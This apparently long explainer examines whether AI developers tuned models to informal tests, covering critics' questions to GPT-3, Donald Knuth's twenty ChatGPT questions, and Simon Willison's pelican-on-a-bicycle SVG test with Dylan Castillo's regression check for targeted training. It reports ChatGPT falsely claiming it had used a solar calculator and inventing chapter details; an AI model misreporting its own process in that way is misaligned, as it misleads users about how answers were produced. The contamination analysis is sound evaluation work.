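A language model gives every possible next word a probability, and software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls the draw. At zero, the software always picks the most likely word, while at higher settings it sometimes picks less likely ones. The test of nonsense questions shows how much can depend on a single draw. When asked how many bonks are in a quoit, the model gave "yo", the start of "yo be real", a probability of 36%, and "A" a probability of 17.5%. At temperature zero, it rejected the question. If words had been drawn in proportion to their probabilities, about one answer in six would have begun with "A", which led to "A quoit has two bonks."

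If half of a model's possible answers to a question are good and each draw is independent, a question it answered badly yesterday has an even chance of getting a good answer today. A critic who asks five such questions again will see at least one apparent repair 31 times out of 32. The success rate for the campfire question may be close to one half, since two other users who tried it published eleven answers between them, and six plainly chose the match.

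Chance alone does not explain Smith's results very well, however. Two of his seven answers on 18 March were right but poorly reasoned, and the other five were evasive. If each of those five questions had an even chance of getting a good answer the next day, all five would do so only one time in 32. Smith may have left out questions whose answers stayed bad, which would make the result less surprising. But he also said that he had asked repeatedly on each day and that the answers had not varied within a day, which would be unlikely if they were random.

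The better explanation is that Smith used two models. OpenAI had released text-davinci-002, a new version of GPT-3, on 15 March, three days before his retest. Another user later ran Smith's questions on the old and new versions with the temperature at zero. The old version's answers matched those of 18 March fairly well, and the new version's matched those of 19 March. The old version's answers tended to be hedged and the new version's more definite, which is the same difference as in the table.

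The dates also make it less likely that someone repaired these particular answers. Smith thought of the questions on 18 March, when the new version was already out, so they can't have been in its training data unless OpenAI changed the model again without announcing it. On 28 March he got a third answer about random grades, which called it "an interesting question" and advised him to use his best judgement. If someone had corrected the answer by hand, it should not have become evasive again nine days later.

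One result does look more like a canned reply. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *Humans pretending to be robots pretending to be human* asked about grape juice and sour milk many times and kept getting Smith's exact answer, even at the maximum temperature. With wine and sour cream instead, the model went back to replying that there was no definitive answer. The participant concluded that people had supplied some of the answers directly. But the new version also repeated itself on other questions, and Davis and Marcus found it much less variable than the 2020 model. When they and Scott Alexander separately gave it a story about a lawyer who considers wearing a bathing suit to court, the first 15 words of the two replies were the same apart from one reordered phrase. Fine-tuning on human preferences can make a model settle on one answer without anyone having written it.

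### What the denial left open

OpenAI denied that it paid people to edit generated answers, but it did not deny that critics' questions had entered its training data. They could have entered through the Playground, since OpenAI's own account of InstructGPT says that the training prompts included ones customers had typed there. If OpenAI selected a question that a critic had typed, a contractor might well have written a good answer, and the next model would have learned from it. OpenAI said that for InstructGPT it had used only prompts sent to an earlier test version, which makes it unlikely that Smith's January questions were among them. It gave no such assurance about later models.

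Published questions could also have entered the training data through ordinary web crawling. Smith's January article and the full list of 157 tests were online before the new version came out. Neither route would show that OpenAI had picked out the critics' questions on purpose.

The best evidence on whether answers were fixed by hand comes from an argument between Alexander and Marcus. In *My Bet* (2022), Alexander gave the newer GPT-3 the six stories from the *Technology Review* article and marked four and a half of its answers right. It now suggested taking the legs off the table, but it also said that Jack, who already had a toy top and did not need another, "will like a bottom". This was weak evidence of improvement, because a model with an even chance on each story would get at least four of six right about one time in three. Alexander also ran nine of Marcus's older questions, which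 GPT-2 had failed, and counted between five and seven correct. He said he had checked these against similar questions of his own, in case OpenAI had added Marcus's by hand, and had found no sign of it, but he did not list the similar questions.

Davis and Marcus responded by running the whole set again. They judged 40 of 80 answers successful, or 50%, compared with 45% in 2020. That difference is within the margin of error, which is about 11 points for 80 questions. Some answers had become worse. One question described six frogs on a log, then said that two left and three joined. GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

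Davis and Marcus offered these figures as evidence that the model had barely improved at common sense, but the figures are also good evidence against rigging. The questions had been public for almost two years, two well-known critics had written them, and the model still failed 40% of them outright. It would probably have failed fewer if OpenAI had assigned someone to fix the answers. A company could have fixed only the six stories in the magazine, but the new answers to those don't look fixed by hand. On the table question, Smith got advice to eat in the dining room, Alexander to remove the legs, and Davis and Marcus to turn the table sideways. These answers would probably have been more alike if a contractor had written a single correct answer for the model.

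### The bet and the later models

Alexander's bet was about DALL-E, OpenAI's image generator. He had predicted that slightly better models would fix its mistakes, and a reader called Vitor bet him that they would not within three years. Alexander used Marcus's questions to explain his confidence. Each time Marcus listed things a model could not do, a larger model did most of them a year or two later. Alexander allowed that Marcus might still be right that the models lacked some ingredient, but thought that none of these failures had identified it. A wiki about his blog lists two later posts under *Gary Marcus* in which he declared victory, the first after three months and the second titled *Now I Really Won That AI Bet*.

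Marcus replied that the general problem remained, even though performance on the particular examples had improved. He wrote that the same kinds of failure mattered if they kept appearing, regardless of how models handled the exact prompts he and Davis had tested. He offered his own bet that, with unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day.

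Alexander declined in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling* (2022) because he expected Marcus to win, but he disagreed about what the failures meant. He had put Marcus's questions to a five-year-old, who scored 73% to GPT-3's 63%, and he doubted that anyone would say the child lacked a model of the world. He gave a 66% chance that by 2030 a language model would make few or no embarrassing mistakes on such problems. They agreed, then, that a later model's success on the old questions would prove little, though Alexander thought a long run of such successes should count as some evidence.

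ChatGPT, released at the end of 2022, handled Hofstadter and Bender's absurd questions without being told to watch for nonsense. In 2023 a user gave GPT-4 the fifteen Marcus questions that Alexander had quoted, and it got them all right.

A perfect score of this kind can't show whether the model had learned to reason or memorised the answers, because either would produce it. One participant in the LessWrong discussion compared GPT-3 to a child who gets a question wrong, hears the right answer from a parent and repeats it the next day. Asking a related question might reveal whether the child understood the explanation, but repeating the original question won't.

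It is unclear how much GPT-4 could have memorised from the web. A defender of the result pointed out that the critics' articles mostly reprinted GPT-3's wrong answers, so a model that copied them should have repeated the mistakes. But Marcus and Davis had also explained the right answers, including tipping the table on its side or removing its legs, and from June 2022 Alexander's post gave correct completions for several stories. One user reworded a couple of the questions and found that GPT-4 did just as well. Rewording is the right kind of check, but two questions are too few to settle whether GPT-4 had memorised the answers.

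Smith had the same difficulty with ChatGPT. In an article for Mind Matters (2023) he reported that it now correctly answered two questions it had earlier got wrong. He posts all his test questions and answers online, and he wrote that he could not tell whether the model had trained on them or its human trainers had responded to his earlier session. This time he did not decide between the two explanations. Instead, he tested it on a final examination that students had taken after ChatGPT's release. It got some of those questions right but did poorly on others that needed critical thinking. This pattern would appear if the model had memorised the published questions, but also if it had memorised nothing and the examination was harder.

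## Donald Knuth's twenty questions to ChatGPT

In April 2023 the computer scientist Donald Knuth had a student put twenty questions to ChatGPT, and in May he posted the answers online with his comments. If an author's fame can make a list of questions a standard test, this list had as good a chance as any. Knuth has been writing *The Art of Computer Programming*, a multi-volume work on algorithms, since 1962, and he created TeX, a typesetting system that mathematicians use for their papers. *Interview with Don Knuth* (Mansour, 2021) lists his 1974 Turing Award, computing's best-known prize, and honorary doctorates from more than thirty universities.

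### The answers and Knuth's verdicts

Knuth was writing to Stephen Wolfram, whose company makes the mathematics program Mathematica. Knuth wrote all twenty questions before he saw any answer, so he couldn't pick ones that ChatGPT had already failed. OpenAI had released GPT-4 a few weeks earlier, but the student had access only to an older model on the ChatGPT website. Knuth told Wolfram that most of the questions tested different skills. He only wanted to see what form the answers took. He commented on each answer but gave no marks.

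In the question closest to his own field, Knuth asked why Mathematica gives the wrong value for Binomial[-1,-1]. The binomial coefficient C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n, and mathematicians extend it to negative numbers by keeping some of its usual rules. ChatGPT replied that the value was undefined and that Mathematica wrongly returned 0. Knuth called this "fouled up beautifully" because he considers 0 correct and Mathematica actually returns 1.

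His premise is open to dispute, because two of the usual rules conflict at C(−1, −1). Pascal's rule is C(n, k) = C(n−1, k) + C(n−1, k−1). If n and k are both 0, it gives 1 = C(−1, 0) + C(−1, −1), and since C(−1, 0) is 1, C(−1, −1) has to be 0. The symmetry rule is C(n, k) = C(n, n−k), because choosing k items to take also determines the n−k items to leave. It makes C(−1, −1) equal to C(−1, 0), which is 1. Wolfram Research's *Binomial* explains that the function keeps symmetry and breaks Pascal's rule at this point. Wolfram Research's *PascalBinomial* (2024) describes a function the company added later, which returns 0.

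Knuth also asked where and when the sun would be directly overhead in Japan on 4 July. ChatGPT named the city of Kagoshima, at noon. Knuth said he didn't remember enough physics to check. A correspondent, Peter Weigel, pointed out that the sun is never overhead north of about 23.5 degrees latitude, while Kagoshima is at about 31.5. Even at noon in midsummer, a metre-long stick there would cast a shadow of about 14 centimetres.

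The next question was "Why did you say that?" ChatGPT replied that it had entered the date and place into a solar calculator. It had no such calculator, so a grader checking for truth would have failed the answer. Knuth was testing whether ChatGPT could work out what "you" and "that" referred to, and he wrote that it had passed "with flying colors".

One of Knuth's questions was how many chapters are in Leon Uris's novel *The Haj*. ChatGPT answered that it has 51 and an epilogue, in three named parts whose chapter counts added up correctly. Knuth thought this read like the best answer so far, but found it was almost entirely wrong. The book has a prelude and 77 chapters. He was struck by how credible the confident tone made the invented details.

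When asked whether the NASDAQ would rise on Saturday, ChatGPT said that share prices are hard to predict and recommended a financial advisor. Knuth rated this answer "Bad" because the stock market is closed on Saturdays.

When asked for a sentence containing only five-letter words, ChatGPT wrote "Silly jokes told with mirth bring mirthful grins." Five of the eight words have five letters. Knuth noted that it had not done what he asked, but he thought most people would do worse. The task is harder for a language model than it looks, because the model receives text as tokens, which are usually several characters long, rather than letter by letter. A commenter on the programming forum Hacker News gave the example of "jokes", which GPT-4o, a later model, receives as two numbered tokens.

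Knuth was impressed overall. He rated the prose well above 99% of what people write, and he admired a "sonnet-haiku" although it was neither a sonnet nor a haiku. He had set out to examine the form of the answers, and it was already very good in the first model he tried. Later models could therefore improve mainly in accuracy, which he had not designed the questions to measure.

### GPT-4 answers the same questions

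Knuth's text was public by 20 May 2023, when Willison quoted it on his blog. Some readers thought the student should have used GPT-4. *"Don Knuth Plays with ChatGPT" but with ChatGPT-4* (Jessime, 2023), posted before the end of the month, gives GPT-4's answers to all twenty questions.

GPT-4's answer about the NASDAQ included the fact that it doesn't normally trade on Saturdays, but only after a paragraph about being unable to predict the future. GPT-4 also gave the correct value that Mathematica returns, and wrote a whole essay without the word "the", which the older model had avoided for only one paragraph. It answered correctly that the sun could not be overhead in Japan on 4 July, but wrongly added that this could not happen on any other day. It can happen at Okinotorishima, a remote Japanese atoll at about 20 degrees north.

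Its answer of 8 chapters for *The Haj* was further off than the earlier one. Its sentence of five-letter words was "Every night Henry reads about magic spells", in which only the last word is the wrong length.

Training on Knuth's page almost certainly does not explain these improvements. OpenAI had released GPT-4 before Knuth thought of the questions, and several of the answers gave September 2021 as the end of its training data. Later models could have trained on the page, which is the main problem with retesting a famous list. Jessime posted only one answer to each question, so some of the differences could be due to chance.

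### The Knuth Optimystic Benchmark

One programmer tried to turn the list into a regular test, the Knuth Optimystic Benchmark, named after Knuth's fifth question, "What is an optimystic?" The programmer planned to put the questions to the latest model daily or weekly and publish the results on a website. A small program asked them in Knuth's order within one conversation, so that "Why did you say that?" still followed the question about the sun. GPT-4 then graded each new answer PASS or FAIL, with an explanation, using Knuth's text, which included the original answers and his comments.

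At the start GPT-4 was both the examiner and the model being tested, so it may have accepted its own errors. Knuth had asked what Winston Churchill thought of Alan Turing, and he believed that a letter the older model quoted was a fabrication. GPT-4's answer in Jessime's rerun didn't mention the letter. It stated that no detailed remarks by Churchill about Turing were on record, but also that Churchill was known to have credited Turing with the biggest single contribution to victory. Knuth had written that he knew of no evidence that Churchill even remembered Turing, so an examiner following his comments should reject that second claim, but one prone to the same error as the candidate might accept it.

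The programmer also found that a question could get a PASS on one run and a FAIL on the next. If five of the twenty questions behaved like coin tosses, the total would often change by one or two between runs of the same model. This variation adds to the wide margin of error in any score out of twenty.

Knuth's comments were also a weak marking scheme. He wrote them for a friend about particular answers, and many don't say what a good answer would be. About a recipe for blueberries, granola and wonton skin, he mainly asked whether anyone dared try it. In his comment on *The Haj*, he says the book has four parts but then describes five. The comments are also on a public web page, next to the questions. A model trained on that page would have had some of the answers in its training data, including that *The Haj* has 77 chapters and that the stock market is closed on Saturdays.

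A grader who followed Knuth's comments could also mark a well-informed answer wrong. In 2025, a commenter in the Hacker News thread *Don Knuth on ChatGPT (07 April 2023)* posted ChatGPT 5 Pro's answer to the binomial question. The answer defended Mathematica's value as a choice of convention and recommended PascalBinomial to anyone who wanted 0. This agrees with Wolfram Research's documentation but not with Knuth, who had called 0 the correct value.

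The commenter suspected that the question had been in the training data. If so, the model did not simply copy Knuth's comment, because its answer disagreed with his. It more likely learned the convention from Wolfram's documentation or looked it up, and neither would be cheating. Another participant, who had apparently tried a newer model, reported "some contamination, some better answers" and said that the model still failed to write a sentence using only five-letter words.

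### Why the list did not become a standard test

A question is convenient for a benchmark if its correct answer stays the same, a program can grade the responses, and a model can't pass by repeating something it has read. Most of Knuth's questions meet none of these conditions.

| Questions | Stable correct answer? | Can a simple program mark it? | Does it resist memorisation? |
|---|---|---|---|
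| Sun over Japan, chapters of *The Haj*, NASDAQ on Saturday | Yes | Yes, if the reply has a fixed format | No |
| Binomial[-1,-1] | Depends on the convention | Not fairly | No |
| Themes in the *Flower Drum Song* ballet | Yes, once the wording is clear | Partly, by looking for song titles | No |
| Five-letter words, essay without "the" | Many answers, but a clear rule | Yes, for the rule | No, one stored example is enough |
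| Bad grammar, recipe, sonnet-haiku, question in a cipher font from Sherlock Holmes | No single answer | No | No, one stored example is enough |
| What Knuth says to Wolfram, and Wolfram to Knuth | No, it depends on what is public | No | No |
| Trump and betel nuts, Churchill on Turing | Only as far as records exist | No | No |
| "Optimystic", Beethoven's 10th Symphony | Several reasonable answers | No | No |
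| "Why did you say that?" | Depends on the previous answer | No | Mostly |
| Most beautiful and ugliest algorithm | No | No | No |

Publication changed the right answer to the first question, what Knuth says to Wolfram about ChatGPT. In April 2023 the only right answer was "I don't know". A month later the letter was on the web, and a good answer would have summarised it. The ballet question has a different fault, which is that it can be misread. Knuth meant the ballet within the musical *Flower Drum Song*, and the tunes in it, but both models' answers treated *Flower Drum Song* as the name of a ballet and discussed the themes of the story.

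Someone could have fixed many of these problems. For example, a program could generate thousands of different requests for sentences with words of a given length, so that a model couldn't pass by memorizing one example. But this would be a new benchmark, with little left of Knuth's list. The Winograd schemas, by contrast, already had two possible answers and a clear marking rule when researchers put them into GLUE. A total score on Knuth's twenty questions would also be hard to interpret, because a recipe, a fact about a novel and an opinion about algorithms would count equally.

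There is no sign that an AI developer has advertised a score on Knuth's questions, or that researchers have used them as a benchmark in a paper. The forum discussion of May 2023 drew 626 comments, but people did not regularly reuse the questions. When the page came up again on the forum in 2025, one participant complained that nobody had at least run the questions on the latest model. Knuth's fame was not enough to make the list a standard test, so companies had little to gain by rigging it.

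### A problem that Knuth could not solve

Knuth didn't need the answer to any question on his list, but in early May 2023 he asked Wolfram a question he did need answered. He wanted to know how to make Mathematica convert hexadecimal (base 16) text such as "2b" into an ordinary number using a particular operator. Wolfram suggested some built-in functions. Later that day he gave the same question to GPT-4, which wrote a one-line function that used the operator. Knuth called this the best possible answer.

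Almost three years later, Knuth (2026) reported in *Claude's Cycles* that Claude Opus 4.6, a model from Anthropic, had solved a much harder problem for him by finding a construction he had been seeking for several weeks. The problem concerns a cube of m × m × m points, each with coordinates i, j and k that run from 0 to m−1. Three one-way arrows leave every point, and each raises a different coordinate by 1, with m−1 wrapping round to 0. The task is to find a rule that works for every m above 2 and divides all the arrows among three closed tours, each of which visits every point exactly once.

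Knuth had solved the case m = 3. His friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, but these did not reveal a general rule. Stappers gave Claude the problem in Knuth's exact words and told it to record its progress after every attempt. Simple formulas failed, and a brute-force search was too slow. On its fifteenth attempt, Claude sorted the points into layers by s, the remainder when i + j + k is divided by m, so that every arrow led from one layer to the next. Random searches then found individual solutions but no general pattern. On the thirtieth attempt, Claude returned to one of those solutions and noticed that the choice of arrow within each layer depended on a single coordinate.

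The next attempt, about an hour after the start, produced a short program. Its rule for the first tour is:

- If s = 0, raise i when j = m−1, and otherwise raise k.
- If s is between 0 and m−1, raise k when i = m−1, and otherwise raise j.
- If s = m−1, raise k when i = 0, and otherwise raise j.

Stappers tested the program for every odd m from 3 to 101, and it worked each time. Knuth then proved that it works for all odd m above 1, and the mathematician Kim Morrison verified the proof in the proof-checking system Lean. Knuth also showed that there are exactly 760 valid solutions of the same general type.

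Claude did not solve the case of even m. After a while it could no longer write and run its test programs properly, and Stappers stopped. Within days Ho Boon Suan, another friend of Knuth's, got a rule for even m of 8 or more from an OpenAI model. A newer OpenAI model, GPT-5.4 Pro, wrote a 14-page proof of the rule that Ho did not have to edit.

In 2023 Knuth told Wolfram that generative AI was "emphatically not for me" and imagined machines that were 0.01% intelligent. He began his later account with "Shock! Shock!", praised a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving," and wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

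This was a much stronger test of ability than the twenty questions, although nobody had planned it as one. As far as Knuth knew, there was no general solution for Claude to have memorised. He later learned of a related paper he had missed, but it did not solve the problem. Success also did not depend on his taste, since a computer could check each tour and a proof could cover all odd m.

The test was less suitable for comparing models. It consisted of one problem, and Knuth might not have written about it if Claude had failed. Stappers had to restart Claude after errors and keep reminding it to record its work, so he also contributed to the result. The problem could also be used only once. When Ho asked GPT-5.4 Pro for the proof, he gave it a link to Knuth's paper, which by then explained the solution for odd m. A fair comparison would need a batch of fresh problems, as in the First Proof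 project.

Knuth's view has continued to change. The abstract for his 3 December lecture, in Stanford's *Donald Knuth's Annual Christmas Lecture 2026* (2026), describes AI tools as unreliable a year ago but now "amazingly helpful". However, readers with language models were also sending him reports of errors in his books, which he had invited for more than fifty years, faster than he could check them. Most of the errors in recent reports had already been found by somebody else. In *Moratorium*, Knuth (2026) announced that he would not look at reports submitted after 25 November until he had posted an updated list of known errors for the book in question.

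## Simon Willison's pelican on a bicycle

Since October 2024, the programmer Simon Willison has asked almost every major language model to "Generate an SVG of a pelican riding a bicycle". He posts the drawings on his blog, often on the day a model comes out. Discussion of Knuth's twenty questions faded after a few weeks, but the pelican became a regular part of model launches, and several developers have put it in their own presentations. An outsider has checked the pelican test for rigging much more thoroughly than anyone checked Knuth's questions or those critics put to GPT-3.

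### Drawing by writing code

An SVG (Scalable Vector Graphics) file is a picture written as text. It lists shapes and their positions, and a web browser draws them. For example, `<circle cx="100" cy="200" r="40"/>` is a circle with a radius of 40 units, centred 100 units from the left edge and 200 from the top. It could be the back wheel of a bicycle. A language model that can only produce text can therefore draw by writing an SVG file.

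The drawing is hard because its coordinates have to be consistent. If the back wheel is centred at (100, 200), two tubes of the frame have to end there. The pedals have to sit between the wheels, and the bird's feet have to reach them. The model normally writes all these numbers without seeing the picture. In his June 2025 talk, *2025 in LLMs so far, illustrated by Pelicans on Bicycles*, Willison told his audience that most of them couldn't draw a bicycle either, because people forget how the triangles of the frame fit together. Pelicans are also hard to draw, and their bodies are the wrong shape for riding a bicycle.

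Letting a model look at its drawing and revise it helps only a little. *Trying out Gemini 3 Pro with audio transcription* (Willison, 2025) describes an experiment in which Robert Glaser let models view their pelicans and revise them until they judged them satisfactory. Most adjusted details but kept the arrangement of bird and bicycle from the first attempt. Willison had tried something similar a few months earlier and also saw little improvement.

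Willison (2024), in *Pelicans on a bicycle*, said he chose the subject because he likes pelicans and was fairly sure that no SVG files of one on a bicycle were in the training data yet. He started with 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. In one drawing by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the bicycle was two circles joined by a triangle, and the pelican was a grey oval with a yellow, banana-shaped beak.

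### From joke to launch-day routine

Willison meant the test as a joke about how absurd it is to compare language models. By June 2025 he had about 30 drawings. To rank them, he had GPT-4.1 Mini pick the better drawing in each of 500 pairings, which cost 18 cents, and turned the results into a chess-style rating. Willison wrote at the end of 2025 that, to his surprise, models that were better overall also tended to draw better pelicans, which he could not really explain.

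Developers had noticed the test by then. The table lists appearances that Willison has recorded.

| Date | Developer | Appearance |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Google | A pelican on a bicycle is on screen for a moment in the keynote of I/O, Google's annual conference |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | Willison talks about the test in a launch video for GPT-5 |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Researchers studying the inner workings of a model examine its response to a pelican SVG and credit Willison |
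| February 2026 | Google | Jeff Dean, who leads work on Gemini, posts an animated pelican with the launch of Gemini 3.1 Pro |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | A pelican in a red neckerchief appears in a video introducing GPT-6 Astra to developers |
| November 2026 | Google | A video for Gemini 4 Carbon shows a game in which the player explores Google's campus as a pelican on a bicycle |

Willison (2025) reports that Alexander Chen made the pelican in the 2025 keynote with a JavaScript drawing library and help from Gemini, so it was not a model's answer to the prompt. The last two appearances come from Willison's *161 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"*, which also records less official uses. In November 2026, the founder of a software service found the prompt among requests from people abusing its free trials. Willison guessed that they used the drawings to identify the service's model, since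 each family of models has a recognisable style.

None of these appearances involved a score, and developers have no agreed score to report, so the pelican is still an informal test rather than a canonical benchmark. However, companies have used the pelican, but not Knuth's questions, in their publicity, so they have at least some motive to do well on it. *Are AI labs pelicanmaxxing?* (Castillo, 2026) reports that Willison's pelicans are often among the most upvoted comments when the forum Hacker News discusses a new model.

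The link between good pelicans and good models weakened in 2026. In April, a small Alibaba model running on Willison's laptop drew a better pelican than Anthropic's new Claude Opus 4.7, which got the bicycle frame wrong twice. Willison (2026) very much doubted that the small model was more useful than Opus. A month later, in *The last six months in LLMs in five minutes*, Willison (2026) said that the pelican had "firmly exceeded its limits as a useful benchmark".

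Willison kept using the test anyway, and it still separates some models. In November, Google added a mid-priced model, Neon, to the Gemini 4 family. Neon drew better pelicans than the cheapest model but worse ones than Carbon, the most expensive. However, Neon scored one point higher than Carbon on a general index of model quality that Google quoted.

### Would a cheating developer be caught?

In November 2025, Willison responded to the worry about rigging mainly by arguing that if a company trained its model for his test, he would catch it by asking for other creatures on other vehicles. He added that even the best models still drew "laughably awful" pelicans, so any such training was going badly. He also quoted a denial by Aidan McLaughlin of OpenAI, "we do not hill climb on svg art". Hill climbing here means repeatedly adjusting a model to raise one particular result.

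The argument from bad drawings held for about three months. In February 2026, Willison thought Google's new model had drawn the best pelican he had seen so far (Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*). A week later, Gemini 3.1 Pro drew him one with a cap, a scarf and a fish in the bicycle's basket. Google had already answered the obvious follow-up question of whether the model could draw other animals on other vehicles. Dean's video showed a frog on a penny-farthing, a giraffe in a tiny car, an ostrich on roller skates, a turtle on a skateboard and a dachshund driving a limousine (Willison, 2026, *Gemini 3.1 Pro*).

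The video is good evidence that Google had not trained its model on the pelican alone, even though Google chose the examples. It also suggests that Google had worked on drawings of this kind. In his May talk, Willison joked that there was "zero chance" of anyone training a model for such a ridiculous task, then showed Dean's video and concluded that maybe the companies had been paying attention.

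Willison checked for rigging occasionally, using one drawing at a time. The Alibaba result made him suspicious enough to use one of his secret backup prompts, a flamingo riding a unicycle. Alibaba's model won that comparison too, with a flamingo in sunglasses and a bow tie. The backup prompt was in effect a held-out set of one question, and he made that question public when he published the result.

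A less conclusive check used a reader's suggestion, a "North Virginia opossum on an e-scooter". GLM-5.1, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, drew a convincing one and animated it. Willison's *155 posts tagged "pelican-riding-a-bicycle"*, an earlier copy of the archive, describes the same request to a different Alibaba model, Qwen3.6-27B. That model's pelican was "outstanding" for a model of its size, but its opossum looked like a grey cat on a futuristic motorcycle. Willison said this pattern would expose a cheat, but it could also appear if opossums are harder to draw than pelicans, or if that one drawing came out badly. A single drawing can't distinguish between these explanations.

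Some readers thought the pattern was more widespread. One commenter on Hacker News reported that certain companies' models did better on well-known requests, such as a pelican on a bicycle or a panda eating a burger, than on equally outlandish ones that nobody had publicised. Testing that claim required having many models draw many combinations of animals and activities, then scoring all the drawings the same way.

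Other people tried to spoil the training data. In April 2026 Steve Cosman set up a public collection of pictures labelled as pelicans riding bicycles, the first of which shows a bear on a snowboard. Willison (2026), in *scosman/pelicans_riding_bicycles*, approved, and added that most of the pelicans he had published himself would also count as poison. The mislabelled pictures could only affect a developer whose crawler collected them by accident, because a company deliberately training for the prompt would choose its own examples. But if a model answered the pelican prompt with a bear on a snowboard, that would reveal that it had trained on the collection, much as reproducing a canary string reveals that a model has trained on the text containing it.

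### Castillo's 1,008 drawings

Dylan Castillo ran the larger test in July 2026. He combined eight animals (pelican, flamingo, heron, otter, raccoon, antelope, whale and cat) with six vehicles (bicycle, unicycle, skateboard, scooter, plane and boat) to make 48 prompts, worded nearly the same as Willison's. He sent each prompt three times to seven models: Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Gemini 3.5 Flash, GLM-5.2, GPT-5.6 Terra, Grok 4.5 and Qwen3.7-Max. The resulting 1,008 drawings cost about $80 in total.

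Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, judged each drawing separately, rating the animal, the vehicle and how well the action made sense from 1 to 5. Castillo averaged the three ratings. He expected a model trained for the prompt to do unusually well on pelicans, on bicycles or on the two together.

The plain average ratings showed no sign of this. Pelicans ranked sixth of the eight animals, behind cats, whales, raccoons, herons and antelopes. Bicycles ranked fifth of the six vehicles, just ahead of planes. Planes did badly partly because some models took "plane" to mean a flat surface and stood the animal on it. The pelican on a bicycle ranked 42nd of the 48 combinations.

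A low rank does not rule out special training, because a pelican on a bicycle may be harder to draw than a cat on a skateboard. The judge found a missing or disconnected part on two-thirds of the bicycles, and a skateboard has fewer parts to get wrong.

Castillo therefore used a regression to split each score into several parts. The first is how well a developer's model draws in general, compared with the others. The second is how hard the combination is, judged from all seven models' results. The rest are boosts specific to a single developer: one for a pelican on any vehicle, one for any animal on a bicycle, and one for a pelican on a bicycle beyond what the other two would predict.

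Suppose the seven models average 3.2 on the pelican on a bicycle. One model generally scores 0.4 above average. It scores another 0.1 higher on pelicans with other vehicles, but no higher on bicycles with other animals. Its expected score on the pelican on a bicycle is 3.2 + 0.4 + 0.1, or 3.7. If it actually averages 4.2, the remaining 0.5 is the boost on that exact combination. A high score is not suspicious if the model draws everything well.

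For pelicans in general, the seven boosts ranged from −0.11 to +0.14 points, and none was close to statistical significance. For bicycles, they ranged from −0.18 for Grok 4.5 to +0.27 for Gemini 3.5 Flash. The Gemini result had a p-value of 0.022, meaning that a difference at least that large would appear about 2% of the time if there were no real boost. But Castillo ran 21 such tests, three for each developer, and at the usual 5% cut-off chance alone should produce about one false positive. The Gemini result was the only one to pass that cut-off, and it would have needed a p-value below about 0.002 to remain significant after the standard correction for 21 tests.

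No boost was significant on the pelican on a bicycle itself. The largest was +0.35, for GLM-5.2 (p = 0.12). If no developer had a real boost and the seven results were independent, at least one would have a p-value that low about 59% of the time. Before he did the analysis, Castillo thought GLM-5.2's first pelican looked slightly better than the model's other drawings, but his impression adds little to the statistics because that pelican is one of the three drawings used for the estimate.

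He also checked whether the models were reproducing a memorised scene. The pelican on a bicycle was the only combination in which all 21 drawings faced right. But 81% of all the drawings with bicycles faced right, as did 78% of those with pelicans, and two other combinations reached 20 out of 21. A commenter on Hacker News suggested that the bicycles face right because photographs usually show a bicycle's right-hand side, where the chain is. Other combinations had recurring details too. Every flamingo on a boat had a sun in the picture, and 38% of the cats on bicycles had a basket.

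A fish in the bicycle's basket has since become more common, at least in the drawings that Willison publishes. In August 2026 models from Google, Alibaba and DeepSeek all drew one, as Gemini 3.1 Pro had in February. Newer models may have learned this from pelican drawings already on the web, but a fish is also an obvious thing to add, since pelicans eat fish and bicycles have baskets. One way to find out is to use Castillo's grid to check whether models add a fish as often when they draw herons on bicycles.

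Willison (2026) said his own spot checks had been far less diligent than Castillo's test, and on Hacker News he admitted he would have loved to catch a company cheating on his "one dumb benchmark".

### What the test could have missed

Castillo warned that his margins of error were wide, about 0.6 points either way on average, and that the test would not pick up smaller boosts. With that margin, a real boost of exactly 0.6 would come out as significant only about half the time, and the test would often miss larger boosts too. For GLM-5.2, the published figures imply a range from about −0.1 to +0.8, which includes both no boost and a fairly large one.

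The margins are wide because each developer's boost on the exact combination depends mainly on three drawings. If Castillo had asked each model for 30 pelicans on bicycles instead of three, the margin would have shrunk to roughly 0.35 points, for about $15 more at his average cost per drawing.

The regression would also miss cheating that all seven developers did equally, because it compares each developer with the average. If they had all trained for the prompt, the combination would only have looked easier than it really is. The plain ranking is some evidence against this. The combination ranked 42nd of 48, about where one would expect given that pelicans and bicycles both scored below average. If every developer had trained on the exact prompt and the training had worked, it should have ranked higher.

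The judge is another weak point. Castillo didn't check whether GPT-5.6 Luna would give a drawing the same score twice, and erratic scoring could hide a real boost. Luna also belongs to the same family as GPT-5.6 Terra, one of the models tested. A general bias toward OpenAI's style would raise Terra's scores on all 48 combinations, and the regression would count that as general drawing ability. Bias would distort the result only if it specifically favored one developer's pelicans on bicycles.

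The choice of models also limits the result. Terra was the middle of three sizes of GPT-5.6, and the Anthropic and Google models tested were cheaper than those companies' best. A company that wanted to impress people with a pelican would presumably put the most effort into its flagship. The test was done before Google and OpenAI released their newer models, including the ones they promoted with pelicans.

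Even with these gaps, Castillo's result makes the crudest kind of rigging unlikely for the seven models he tried. A model that had memorised a good pelican on a bicycle but was otherwise mediocre at drawing would probably have stood out by well over 0.6 points. He could not rule out broader training. Another commenter on Hacker News argued that any competent researcher who wanted better pelicans would vary the animals and vehicles at random during training, so that the skill carried over. A model trained this way would do well across Castillo's whole grid, and his test could not distinguish it from one that was good at drawing.

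### Is it cheating to practise drawing?

Castillo thinks the most likely explanation for the improvement is that developers train their models to draw SVGs in general, which he calls "SVGmaxxing". In its announcement of Gemini 3.1 Pro, Google listed animated SVGs first among the model's practical uses, but did not describe the training behind them. In October 2026 Willison wrote that Google was the only developer he knew to have invested in SVG specifically, and that its staff had boasted about their pelicans before.

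This kind of training does not require a large company. Willison's archive mentions Surya Narreddi, who taught an Alibaba model to write code that draws watercolour-style pictures. Narreddi used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts and training strengthens the behaviour that earned a high reward.

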